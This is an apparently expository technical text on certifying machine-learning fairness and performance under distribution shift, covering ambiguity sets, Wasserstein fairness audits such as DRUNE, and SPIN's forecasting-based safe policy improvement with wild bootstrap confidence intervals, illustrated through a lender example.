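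The certificates cover only deployment populations in which every protected group has the same proportion of each label. For example, a lender could use them only if women and men will repay at equal rates. The certificates also bound the overall loss rather than a gap between groups. However, if the error rate is at most ε for every combination of group and label, demographic parity and equalized odds both hold to within ε in such a population.

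The table gives the certified error rates that Kang and colleagues reported for a small neural network on the Adult income data. They compared the network with a hypothetical model that has the same error rate, 0.148, in all four subpopulations. The last column gives the exact worst case over the whole Hellinger ball, without the restriction on labels, for any model with an overall error rate of 0.148.

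| ρ | Network, proportions only | Equal-error model, proportions only | Network, any change | Equal-error model, any change | Whole ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.148 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.261 |
| 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.148 | 0.559 | 0.553 | 0.537 |
| 0.5 | 0.397 | 0.148 | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.808 |

If the error rate is the same in every subpopulation, changing only their proportions cannot raise the overall error rate. Equal error rates make almost no difference when anything can change, because the worst case can raise the error rate inside every subpopulation. The certificates for arbitrary change are slightly higher than the worst case over the whole ball, although they apply to fewer populations. The method covers the possible proportions with a grid and rounds in the cautious direction, which adds some slack.

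The proportions-only problem generally isn't convex, because its objective multiplies each group's share by each label's share, though Kang and colleagues describe it as convex. A standard solver could therefore stop below the true maximum and make the certificate too low. With two groups and two labels, only two shares are free, so one can check the result by searching a fine grid.

Confidence intervals around the unknown quantities in each subpopulation account for sampling error. With two groups and two labels, the total error probability is eight times that of each interval if only proportions change and 12 times if anything can change. A successor, *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), audits group fairness with Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data have to move to turn one distribution into another.

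The lender can apply the same separation to regions. For the candidate that flags 10% and 18%, the reweighted upper bound is 0.172 when 60% of the women who would repay come from region 2, which is 0.028 below the limit of 0.20. The bound therefore stays within the limit even if the distribution within each region also changes by up to 0.028 in total variation. With a single total variation ball around the old population, the lender could certify this model only up to a radius of 0.059, enough for region 2's share to rise from 30% to about 36%.

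### Choosing the radius

Training data can't determine the radius, because the same dataset could come before a small change or a large one, and a radius that is too small or too large worsens results. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares worst-case training, which minimizes the worst loss over a ball of distributions, with robust satisficing, in which the user sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius. Robust satisficing can do better when the radius is well below the true shift. Worst-case training does better once the ball includes the new population, but its results worsen if the radius is much too large.

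For a single 0–1 rate, choosing a total variation radius is close to assuming the conclusion. A lender who sets the radius to 0.04 is assuming, among other things, that the false-positive rate will rise by at most 4 percentage points. The ambiguity set is more useful when the lender has separate evidence about the distance between the distributions, or when one radius has to cover many models and constraints.

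Past shifts are one source of evidence for choosing the radius. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) recommends a chi-squared radius about as large as the expected shift, plus a margin for estimation error that depends on the sample size. In one of its simulations, a bound that ignored the shift put the welfare effect at no lower than −0.091, but the true effect in the new population was −0.206. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) derives the radius from the estimated chance that each feature will shift. Without further information, it assumes that numerical features are equally likely to move up or down, which would be a poor assumption for incomes during a recession.

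Even if the lender plans for the largest of the past five shifts, next year's shift has a 1/6 chance of exceeding it, assuming all six are equally likely to be the largest. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 past shifts, and the lender would still need to allow for errors in the safety test.

The lender could also choose the radius by testing several on existing data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tries a grid of radii, finds the best decision for each, and checks how often the resulting certificate holds on fixed batches of data. The lender could use past quarters as batches, but the chosen radius would reflect only the kinds of change those quarters contained. Small errors in the radius can matter. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) found the coverage of chi-squared prediction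 sets so sensitive to the radius ρ that it was hard to reach the desired coverage without making the sets too large.

Samples from deployment can't generally certify a total variation radius. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves that, for continuous data, any upper confidence bound valid for all distributions must equal 1, the largest possible distance, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any sample size, even if the two populations are identical. Two samples of continuous data almost never share a value, so they can't rule out that the populations have no values in common.

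The lender can get a lower bound on the distance by picking an event, such as an income below $30,000, and comparing its frequency in the two samples. New data can therefore show that a radius is too small, but not that it is large enough. The impossibility result doesn't apply to the regional mix, which has only two categories.

Hore and Barber avoid this problem by adding the same random noise to both samples and bounding the total variation between the blurred populations. This bound doesn't limit differences finer than the noise. It would limit how much the share of positive predictions differs between the populations for a classifier that receives only blurred features, but a classifier with a sharp threshold on unblurred income could still behave very differently in the two populations.

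**Reporting the largest radius that passes** avoids choosing one in advance. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives this as a measure of stability,

I = inf {KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[loss] ≥ t},

the smallest shift that raises the expected loss to an unacceptable level t. For the lender's original candidate, with the rate of 0.16 treated as known, the smallest KL shift that brings the false-positive rate to 0.20 is 0.0056. To allow for sampling error, the lender can calculate the radius from the upper bound on p instead. Searching for the largest radius doesn't use more of δ.

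*A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) points out that a KL divergence can be translated into the sample size needed to detect the shift, which makes a value like 0.0056 easier to interpret. By a standard approximation, detecting a shift of that size would take about 500 observations, so the model could begin to violate its constraint before the shift was detectable in a small monitoring sample.

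Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure the smallest KL shift that changes the sign of a statistical estimate, and define versions in which only chosen variables shift. For the lender, the natural variable is region. If only the regional mix can change, the candidate reaches its limit when region 2's share is 50%, a KL divergence of 0.087. That is about 16 times the 0.0056 needed when applicants can change in any way.

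## Wasserstein audits of group fairness

Total variation, chi-squared and KL divergence depend on how probable the outcomes are, but not on how far apart they are. Suppose three applicants have credit scores of 580, 600 and 620, and a year later every score is one point higher. The old and new scores have no value in common, so the total variation is 1, the largest possible, and chi-squared and KL divergence are infinite. A rise of 100 points would give the same results.

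The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability. If c(z, z′) is the cost of moving from z to z′, then

W_q(P, Q) = inf over transport plans of (E[c(z, z′)^q])^(1/q),

where a transport plan sets out how much probability goes from each old point to each new one. With q = 1 this is the average distance moved, and with q = ∞ it is the longest distance that anyone moves. A one-point rise in every score gives a distance of 1 and a 100-point rise gives 100, even though the old and new scores never coincide.

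In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi use this distance to audit group fairness. Their audit computes the largest gap between two groups over a ball of radius ρ, and the classifier passes if that gap is at most a tolerance ε.

### From a search over distributions to one number

For example, the gap between men's and women's approval rates is the mean of a function f that equals 1/p_m for an approved man, −1/p_w for an approved woman and 0 for anyone rejected, where p_m and p_w are the two groups' shares of applicants. The audit has to find the largest mean of f over all distributions in the ball.

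Pick any λ ≥ 0 and think of it as a price on movement. For any distribution Q in the ball, the mean of f is the mean of f minus the price of the moves, plus that price. The price is at most λρ^q on average, so

E_Q[f] ≤ λρ^q + E_P[max over x′ of (f(x′) − λ·d(x, x′)^q)],

where d is the distance between an applicant's old features x and new features x′. Strong duality, a standard theorem for these balls, says that the smallest such bound over λ is exactly the worst case. As with the KL ball, only one number is left to search over. For q = ∞, the price drops out, and the worst case simply moves each applicant by up to ρ in whichever direction widens the gap.

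### A threshold at 600

Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 600. It approves 60% of men and 58% of women, and each group makes up half of the applicants. Within 60 points of the threshold, every one-point band contains 0.5% of each group.

In the worst case, men just below the threshold of 600 move above it, and women just above it move below it. With q = ∞ and a radius of 5 points, 2.5% of the men gain approval and 2.5% of the women lose it, so the gap grows from 2 to 7 percentage points.

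With q = 1, the radius limits only the average move, so the worst-case shift can leave most applicants where they are and move only those near the threshold. A radius of 1 point is enough to move everyone on the harmful side within 20 points of the threshold across it, which adds 20 percentage points to the gap. The dual formula gives the same increase. At λ = 0.1, moving someone is worthwhile up to a distance of 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20 points, and the two terms of the formula add 0.1 each.

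| Radius in points | Gap if ρ limits the longest move (q = ∞) | Gap if ρ limits the root mean square move (q = 2) | Gap if ρ limits the average move (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 10.4 | 22 |
| 4 | 6 | 23.3 | 42 |

The effect of a given radius therefore depends heavily on q. Ehyaei and colleagues show that, for small radii, the increase in the gap scales as ρ^(q/(q+1)) when there are applicants right up to the threshold, which is why quadrupling the radius in the last column only doubles the increase. If nobody scored within 10 points of the threshold, changing any decision would require moving a score by at least 10 points. A radius of 0.25 with q = 1 could then add at most 5 percentage points to the gap instead of 10.

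Group size also affects the worst-case gap, but only for finite q. If women were 10% of applicants, lowering one woman's score would use as much of the radius as before but change the women's approval rate by more. At q = 1 and a radius of 1, the worst-case gap would be 35 points instead of 22. At q = ∞ it would still be 3. Ehyaei and colleagues say that a small minority makes the audit much harder to pass, but for q = ∞ they infer this from a simplified sufficient condition that, unlike their exact formula, divides by the smaller group's share.

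### The DRUNE estimator

For real data, the team provides an algorithm called DRUNE (distributionally robust unfairness estimator). It measures how far each applicant is from the classifier's decision boundary, then treats the worst case as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit. Each man the classifier rejects and each woman it approves is an item. The item's weight is the applicant's distance to the boundary raised to the power q, and its value is 1 divided by the group's share. DRUNE sorts the applicants by value per unit of weight and moves them across the boundary in that order until it reaches the limit. It can move a fraction of the last applicant's probability. A second run with the groups swapped finds the worst gap in the other direction.

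Sorting is fast, so the hard part is computing the distance to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, this distance has a simple formula. For other classifiers, DRUNE uses Newton's method to solve equations that the nearest boundary point must satisfy. More distant boundary points can also satisfy them, and if the method converges to one of those, it overestimates the distance and therefore underestimates how bad the worst case is. An alternative version computes distances on a grid, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of features.

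The radius is in the units of the features, so the result also depends on how the user scales income relative to, say, years of employment.

### What the ball keeps fixed

The audit assigns an infinite cost to changing anyone's group or label. Only features can move. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the ball then consists of exactly those distributions Q for which

Q(s, y) = P(s, y) for every group s and label y, and Σ P(s, y) · W_q(Q_{s,y}, P_{s,y})^q ≤ ρ^q,

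where P_{s,y} and Q_{s,y} are the old and new distributions of features among people with group s and label y. Every group keeps its share of the population and its proportion of each label. This is the reverse of Shifty's assumption, so the Wasserstein audit covers the changes that a test of group proportions leaves out, and leaves out the ones that such a test covers.

This omission doesn't affect an audit of equalized odds, because that constraint doesn't depend on the shares of groups or labels. But demographic parity can break when the proportion of women who would repay changes, and the ball excludes that change. An auditor who checks only parity could leave the label out of the transport cost, since parity doesn't depend on labels. The change would then count as a movement in women's features.

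The lender's regions are harder to handle. If the transport cost also rules out changes of region, the ball excludes the shift from 70/30 to 40/60. If it doesn't, the new mix counts as a change in applicants' features, and the radius has to be large enough to include it. Suppose scores are 40 points lower in region 2 than in region 1, within every group and label. Moving 30% of applicants to region 2 then shifts scores by an average of 12 points across all applicants. In the threshold example, a ball of that radius with q = 1 allows an approval gap of more than 60 percentage points, so hardly any classifier could pass.

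### Allowing both kinds of change

Duality also applies because the proportions are fixed, which makes the gap the mean of a fixed function f. The approval rate for women is a ratio with the share of women in the denominator, so if that share can vary, f depends on Q.

A set that allows both kinds of change therefore needs a range for the group proportions and a separate radius for the features within each group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* builds a set with these two levels and lets the user choose a large radius for the proportions alone. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) combines the worst mix of groups with a Wasserstein ball around each group's data. Both papers give training methods, so a lender would still have to test the trained model.

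For a limit on a single rate, the test could reuse the earlier argument about the worst mix. For example, the candidate wrongly flags 10% of women in region 1 and 18% in region 2. If small movements in features could raise these rates to 12% and 21%, and at most 60% of the women are in region 2, the worst-case rate is 0.4 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.174, before any margin for sampling error. This works because the worst movement within a region doesn't depend on the mix.

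### The finite-sample certificate

DRUNE centres its ball on the sample because the true population is unknown. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case gap over this ball is at least as large as the gap in the true population. The result holds for every classifier in the chosen family at once, so it covers a classifier trained on the same sample.

The proof needs several conditions besides the infinite costs. The classifier must ignore the group attribute and approve an applicant when a smooth score is at least zero. Near the boundary, the score must change at some minimum rate, so that an applicant with a score close to zero is also close to the boundary. The share of applicants within a small distance of the boundary must also be at most proportional to that distance. This last condition fails if many applicants sit exactly at the threshold, as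 can happen with rounded scores. An arbitrarily small movement could then change the gap by a large amount.

The inequality covers sampling error in the original population, but it doesn't guarantee that the sample's worst case exceeds the gap in every population within ρ of the original. A companion result bounds the sample's worst case above by the population's worst case at a slightly larger radius, which limits how conservative the audit can be. Ehyaei and colleagues also present this result as a way to bound the population's worst case from the sample, but that would require the opposite inequality. Certifying fairness after a shift requires a ball around the sample large enough to cover both the shift and the sampling error. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, report that guarantees of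 this general type can cover shifts at test time.

### How the sample requirement grows with dimension

An older way to get a certificate is to make the Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true population. With d features and sample size N, the necessary radius shrinks only like N^(−1/max(d, 2q)). For 20 features and q = 2, halving the radius would take about a million times as much data.

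The infinite costs also make the distance between the sample and the population infinite whenever their group proportions differ, even if the sample is 49.8% women and the population is 50% women. No ball around the sample then contains the population, so the argument works only if the sample's proportions match the population's exactly, for instance because the auditor fixed them in advance.

Ehyaei and colleagues avoid the dependence on d by using a theorem from Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*. The ball's worst-case gap now only has to exceed the population's gap, which is a much weaker requirement than the ball containing the population. The radius can then shrink like N^(−1/4) whatever the number of features, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The rate would be N^(−1/2) for a smooth function, but approval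 jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. The proof replaces the jump with a slope that gets steeper as the radius shrinks, which slows the rate.

The theorem's constants grow with the square root of the number of model parameters and become larger when one group is small. Even for a linear classifier with a single feature, weights scaled to length 1, two groups of equal size and q = 2, the printed constants require about 3 × 10¹⁵ applicants for a radius of 0.01 and 30 million for a radius of 1. The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so the audit may work with far less data, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

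### The experiments

The team used eight datasets: Adult, ACS Income, Bank Marketing, Heritage Health, MEPS (medical spending), HELOC (home equity credit), CelebA and Law School. In one experiment they drew a sample of 1,000 records and measured demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, repeating this 10,000 times per setting. They did this both with a new classifier for each sample and with one fixed classifier. The measured gaps varied widely, especially on HELOC.

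Much of that variation is sampling error. With 500 people from each group and approval rates near 50%, the measured gap has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Even if the classifier and the population never changed, 95% of samples would give gaps within a range about 12 points wide.

The other experiment tested DRUNE on HELOC, where the two groups were people above and below the median age. Each of 10,000 runs drew 1,000 records, trained a support vector machine and computed the worst-case gap with ρ = 0.01 and q = 2. The researchers compared it with the classifier's gap on the full dataset, which served as the true value. They report that the worst case exceeded the true gap "with high probability", but they show this only in a plot and don't give the percentage of runs. An appendix instead lists a radius of 0.001 and 1,000 runs.

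This is evidence that a small ball can account for sampling error with far fewer records than the theorem requires. It doesn't test distribution shift, because the samples and the true value came from the same data, and it doesn't show how to choose a radius for a real shift.

### Auditing one finished model

A lender with a finished model and fresh held-out data can get a simpler certificate for q = ∞, though the team's method doesn't include it. In the threshold example with a radius of 5 points, the worst-case approval rate is the share of men who score at least 595 (62.5%) and the share of women who score at least 605 (55.5%). Because these are ordinary proportions, Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 10,000 held-out people from each group and δ = 0.05 split between the two rates, it adds a margin of 1.36 points to each, so the gap is at most 9.7 points. The lender can run the same test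 in the other direction without further correction, because the model must pass both.

This certificate covers every population in which applicants' features have moved by at most the radius within their groups. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of features. With a more complex classifier, the lender needs each person's distance to the decision boundary. A lower limit on that distance also works, because understating it only makes the test stricter.

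### Safety constraints in control and planning

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use the same idea to decide when a vehicle should switch from a fast controller to a cautious backup. Their method simulates many runs under the assumed noise and counts a run as a failure if it comes within a safety margin of danger. The margin is proportional to the radius of a Wasserstein ball with q = ∞. If an upper confidence bound on the failure rate is low enough, the certificate holds for every noise distribution in the ball. In simulations from 25 starting points, the method kept a simple vehicle model safe 96% of the time, compared with 4% to 28% for four other methods. A simulated racing car completed 92% of its half laps safely with the method and 76% without it. The guarantee assumes a known radius, and its confidence level applies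 to each time step separately, so the chance of a wrong certificate grows over a drive.

*Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson, 2026) uses Wasserstein balls to schedule power plants and staff so that the plans meet demand with a chosen probability. The robust policies were more conservative when the test data matched the training data. After a shift, these policies cut total costs by up to 76.5% relative to policies trained to copy past optimal decisions.

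## Forecasting how a policy will perform

A worst-case test over a set of distributions is strict because it protects against change in any direction. If conditions have been drifting, past data may also show where they are heading. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) used such trends to extend Seldonian algorithms to environments that keep changing. Its method, SPIN, estimates how a policy would have performed at each point in the past, fits a trend to the estimates and extends it into the future. SPIN's forecasting method comes from Prognosticator, an algorithm without a safety guarantee introduced in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020).

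### A process that changes between episodes

These methods deal with sequences of decisions. Suppose the lender takes on one newly overdue loan each month and decides every day whether to wait, send a reminder or offer a new payment plan. Each month is an episode. Each day the loan has a state, such as the amount owed and the days since the last contact. The lender takes an action and receives a reward, such as the borrower's payment minus the cost of collecting it.

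A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Within an episode, the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a nonstationary decision process, these probabilities can change from one episode to the next, for example when unemployment rises. The possible states and actions, the discount factor and the distribution of starting states stay the same. SPIN treats each episode's MDP as partly random. Policy performance J(π, i) is the expected return of π in episode i, averaged over the MDPs that could occur.

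The lender has data from episodes 1 to k and wants to know J(π, k + Δ), policy π's performance Δ episodes later. With such forecasts, it can require a new policy to do no worse than the existing one in that episode.

### Why the past alone guarantees nothing

Two processes can be identical up to episode k, after which every reward is the highest possible in one and the lowest possible in the other. Past data can't distinguish them, so an algorithm's forecasts will have the same distribution in both. If its 95% confidence interval is valid in both processes, it must contain the highest possible performance at least 95% of the time and the lowest at least 95% of the time. It therefore contains both at least 90% of the time, which makes it useless.

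One remedy is to limit how fast the environment can change. Let R_max be the largest size of a reward and ε_R the largest change in any expected reward between consecutive episodes. For each state and action, add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the next state, and let ε_P be the largest such total. Chandak and colleagues prove that

|J(π, i) − J(π, i + Δ)| ≤ LΔ, where L = γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)² + ε_R/(1 − γ).

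A Lipschitz bound limits how much a policy's performance can change when the rewards or transition probabilities change. A change in rewards matters at every step, and the discount factors over all steps sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the bound includes that factor. A change in transition probabilities also alters which states the policy visits later, so the bound for transitions has a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

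Suppose the discount is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and only the transitions change, with ε_P = 0.001. Performance can range from −100 to 100, and the bound allows it to move by

0.99 × 1 × 0.001/0.01² = 9.9

in a single episode. After 21 episodes, the bound allows any value at all.

A small change in transitions can change performance by nearly this much. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step while it works and loses 1 at every step after it breaks, in an episode with no time limit. If it never breaks, its performance is 100. If the chance of breaking rises to 0.0005 per step (ε_P = 0.001), performance falls to 90.6. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the bound is exact, but they set γ to zero, so the example tests only the reward term.

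### Assuming a trend in performance

SPIN instead makes an assumption about performance itself. For every policy there must be coefficients c₁, …, c_d such that

J(π, i) = c₁b₁(i) + … + c_d b_d(i)

for every episode from 1 to k + Δ. The b's are basis functions of time, which the user chooses in advance. With the single function b₁(i) = 1, performance is constant, as standard methods assume. Adding b₂(i) = i allows a straight line. A Fourier basis uses sine and cosine waves of several frequencies and can describe many smooth curves. The formula is linear in the coefficients, so the curve doesn't have to be a straight line.

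The performance of π in the MDP that actually occurs can differ from this trend by random noise. The noise must have mean zero and be independent across episodes, but its distribution can be unknown and can vary between episodes and policies.

Under this assumption, a forecast needs only one number per episode instead of a model of borrowers and the economy. The assumption is strong, because the same formula must describe both the episodes in the data and the future one. A goodness-of-fit test only checks how well the trend describes past episodes, so it can't show that the trend will continue.

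### How a policy would have done in the past

The lender can't simply look up the past performance of a new policy, because it was following a different one. Let βᵢ be the behaviour policy, the one in use in episode i, and let Sₜ, Aₜ and Rₜ be the state, action and reward at step t. SPIN estimates the new policy's performance in that episode as

Ĵ(π, i) = Σₜ wₜγᵗRₜ,

where wₜ is the product of the ratios π(A|S)/βᵢ(A|S) for all the actions up to and including step t. This importance weight measures how much more likely π was than βᵢ to take those actions. Later actions can't affect Rₜ, so the weight leaves them out.

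As an example, a two-day episode has rewards of 3 and 4, with no discounting. The behaviour policy chose each action with probability 0.5, and the new policy would have chosen the same actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. The importance weights are 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 on the first day and 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 on the second, so the estimate of the new policy's return is 1.6 × 3 + 1.92 × 4 = 12.48, compared with an observed return of 7.

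The estimates are correct on average, though any single estimate can be far from the truth. The lender doesn't need to know the transition probabilities because they are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio. The method requires each behaviour policy to give every action at least some minimum probability in every state.

The estimates can be extremely noisy because the ratios multiply. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random and the new policy always takes the first. Over 10 decisions, only one episode in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout. Its final reward gets a weight of 1,024, while the final reward in every other episode gets a weight of zero.

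### Fitting and extending the trend

SPIN fits the coefficients by least squares. If Y is the column of past estimates and B is the matrix whose row i contains the basis functions at episode i, the forecast is

Ĵ(π, k + Δ) = b(k + Δ)(BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀY,

where b(k + Δ) is the row of basis functions at the future episode.

Suppose the estimates for a new policy in episodes 1 to 4 are 10, 9, 8 and 7. Their average is 8.5, while a safe policy stays at 6.5. But the estimates fall by 1 each episode, along the line 11 − i, so the forecast for episode 6 (Δ = 2) is 5. A test that assumes stationarity would compare 8.5 with 6.5 and favour the new policy just before it becomes the worse choice.

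The forecast is also a weighted sum of the past estimates, with weights that depend only on the basis and the episode numbers.

| Episode | Estimate | Weight in the average | Weight in the forecast for episode 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.25 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.25 | 1.3 |

With negative weights, a better result in episode 1 lowers the forecast by making the decline steeper. An ordinary weighted average could never fall below 7 here, even if it strongly favoured recent episodes. Negative weights also allow a policy that was worse than another in every past episode to have the higher forecast if its performance is rising. Prognosticator searches for a policy by adjusting the policy's parameters to raise the forecast. With a straight-line fit, this favours policies that did well recently and badly long ago.

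If the lender plans to keep a policy for several episodes, both methods can average the forecasts. Over episodes 5 to 8, the policy with falling performance would average 4.5.

In a stationary environment, the forecast weights add up to 1 if the basis includes a constant. Chandak and colleagues prove that the forecast is then unbiased and converges to the true performance as episodes accumulate, provided the past estimates are independent. However, it is noisier than the average of those estimates. If every estimate has the same variance σ², the forecast for episode 6 has a standard error of 1.64σ, compared with 0.5σ for the average. With 100 episodes and a forecast one episode ahead, the standard errors are 0.20σ and 0.10σ.

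A second version of Prognosticator reduces the noise from importance weights. It fits the trend to the observed returns, weighting each episode in the regression by its importance weight. An episode that the new policy could never have produced then drops out, whereas the standard version counts it as a performance of zero. The weighted version is biased in small samples, though it also converges to the right answer in a stationary environment.

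The weighted version did best in simulations of diabetes treatment, where the estimates were especially noisy. The standard version did no better there than a method that gave all past episodes equal weight. Both versions beat methods that only adapted to past data in simulations of a recommender system and a moving target when the environment changed. These comparisons used the best of 2,000 parameter settings for each algorithm, which a real user wouldn't know in advance.

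*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) reports that combining importance-weighted estimates with time-series forecasts greatly reduced mean squared error on real digital marketing data.

### Why ordinary t intervals fail

A safety test needs a confidence interval as well as a forecast. The standard interval for a regression uses Student's t distribution, which assumes that the errors are normal and have the same variance in every episode. Both assumptions probably fail here, because importance weights produce many small estimates and a few huge ones, and the variance changes whenever the behaviour policy does.

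In the four-episode example, suppose the estimates for episodes 1 to 3 have a variance of 1 and the estimate for episode 4 has a variance of 9. Episode 4 also has the largest weight in the forecast, so the forecast's true variance is

0.64 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.36 × 1 + 1.69 × 9 = 16.2.

A formula that gives every episode the average variance of 3 produces 8.1. The resulting standard error is about 30% too small.

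SPIN therefore gives each episode its own variance estimate, the square of its residual êᵢ, the difference between the estimate and the fitted trend. If vᵢ is the episode's weight in the forecast, the squared standard error is

ŝ² = Σᵢ vᵢ²êᵢ².

This allows for unequal variances, but *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) warns that such estimates can be much too low in small samples. Fitting the line to the data makes the residuals smaller than the true errors. SPIN also requires the distribution of the t statistic, which is the forecast error divided by ŝ.

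### The wild bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates that distribution by creating many artificial datasets that resemble the real one. The usual versions don't suit this problem. The pairs bootstrap redraws whole observations, which treats the episode numbers as random. The residual bootstrap keeps the episodes but shuffles the residuals among them. As MacKinnon (2012) points out in *Inference Based on the Wild Bootstrap*, this assumes all the errors have the same distribution.

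The wild bootstrap leaves each residual in its own episode and changes only its sign. An episode with a large error therefore keeps a large error in every artificial dataset. Suppose the four estimates are now 10.5, 8.5, 7.5 and 7.5. The fitted line is still 11 − i, the forecast for episode 6 is still 5, and ŝ is 0.82. The procedure is:

1. Calculate the residuals, which are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5.
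2. Toss a coin for each episode to decide whether to reverse the sign of its residual. One possible result is −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.
3. Add the new residuals to the fitted line. This gives an artificial history of 9.5, 9.5, 8.5 and 7.5.
4. Fit a new line to this history and repeat the forecast, which is now 6.3. The standard error from the new residuals is 0.36, so the artificial t statistic is t* = (6.3 − 5)/0.36 = 3.6.
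5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and sort the values of t*. SPIN uses 500 repetitions in its safety test.

In the artificial world, the true performance in episode 6 is known to be 5, so t* measures how far a forecast can miss. If t*_q is the value below which a fraction q of the results fall, the confidence interval runs from

Ĵ(π, k + Δ) − ŝ · t*₁₋δ/₂ to Ĵ(π, k + Δ) − ŝ · t*_δ/₂.

The lower limit uses the upper end of the t* distribution because a forecast that is too high means the truth lies below it.

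Four episodes are too few for this method. They allow only 16 patterns of signs, and in two of them all the new residuals are equal. The artificial history is then a perfect line, the standard error is zero, and t* is infinite. Each of these two patterns has a probability of 1/16, which is more than the 2.5% in each tail of a 95% interval, so the exact interval extends to infinity in both directions, which is uninformative but errs on the side of caution.

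### What the coverage theorem promises

Chandak and colleagues prove that, as the number of past episodes k goes to infinity,

Pr(J(π, k + Δ) lies in the interval) → 1 − δ.

The theorem assumes that performance follows the trend with independent noise, that the behaviour policies give every action at least some minimum probability, that episodes are independent, and that the trend is modelled with a Fourier basis. As printed, the basis contains the terms sin(2πni) and cos(2πni) for whole numbers n. Because the episode number i is also whole, the sine terms always equal 0 and the cosine terms always equal 1, so the user must first rescale time, for instance by dividing i by the length of a cycle.

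The proof relies on a result from *Asymptotic Theory and Wild Bootstrap Inference with Clustered Errors* (Djogbenou, MacKinnon and Nielsen, 2019), which shows that the distribution of t* approaches that of the real t statistic as the number of independent groups of observations grows. In SPIN, each group is a single episode.

Like their result, the coverage theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many episodes. It doesn't establish how many episodes are enough, and for any finite number the interval may miss the true performance more often than δ allows.

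Suppose a new policy would always take an action that costs the lender 10, and the behaviour policy took it only 2% of the time. Each episode is a single choice between this action and one that costs nothing. In 50 episodes, there is a 36% chance that the data never include the costly action. Every estimate and residual is then zero, so the forecast is zero with no apparent uncertainty, although the true performance is −10. All the theorem's assumptions can hold here, yet a nominal 95% interval misses the true performance at least 36% of the time.

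Random signs also fail to reproduce skewed errors, because each residual's sign is as likely to be flipped as kept. This matters for importance-weighted estimates, which often have one long tail.

Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2020) examined 960 combinations of a test statistic and a version of the wild bootstrap in *How Reliable are Bootstrap-based Heteroskedasticity Robust Tests?* They used 10 observations and a nominal error probability of 5%. For each of 826 combinations, they found a regression problem and a pattern of unequal variances in which the test rejected a true hypothesis nearly every time.

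No version was reliable at every combination of sample size (10, 20 or 30) and error level (5% or 10%) tested. Two versions were reliable at the 5% level, but both adjust the residuals and replace SPIN's coin tosses with a different random multiplier. These are worst cases, and a smooth trend over time may be much easier to handle. Still, a lender with 24 months of data can't rely on the theorem alone.

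Even with unlimited data, the interval covers only expected performance. The MDP that occurs in episode k + Δ may be unusually bad for the policy, and the lender's return that month also depends on chance. An interval for the return itself would have to be wider.

### What can make the forecast wrong

A forecast can fit the past almost perfectly and still be wrong because the user chose the wrong basis. The table compares a straight line with a 12-month cycle (a constant, one sine and one cosine), both fitted to the estimates 10, 9, 8 and 7.

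| Episode | Straight line | 12-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 9.0 |

The two curves differ by less than 0.05 in each of the first four months but by 7 points in month 9. The lender might choose between them by asking why performance is falling. A seasonal drop in borrowers' incomes would suggest the cycle, but a competitor gradually attracting the best borrowers would not. If the basis is wrong, the noise estimated from past residuals won't include the extrapolation error.

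Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, criticise Prognosticator on similar grounds. They argue that it is hard to predict the future from a period's number alone, and that dividing the data into many short periods leaves too few observations in each. Their estimator, OPFV, uses recurring features of time instead. For example, it predicts performance next December by reweighting data from past Decembers and using a separate model of the rewards to account for other changes between years.

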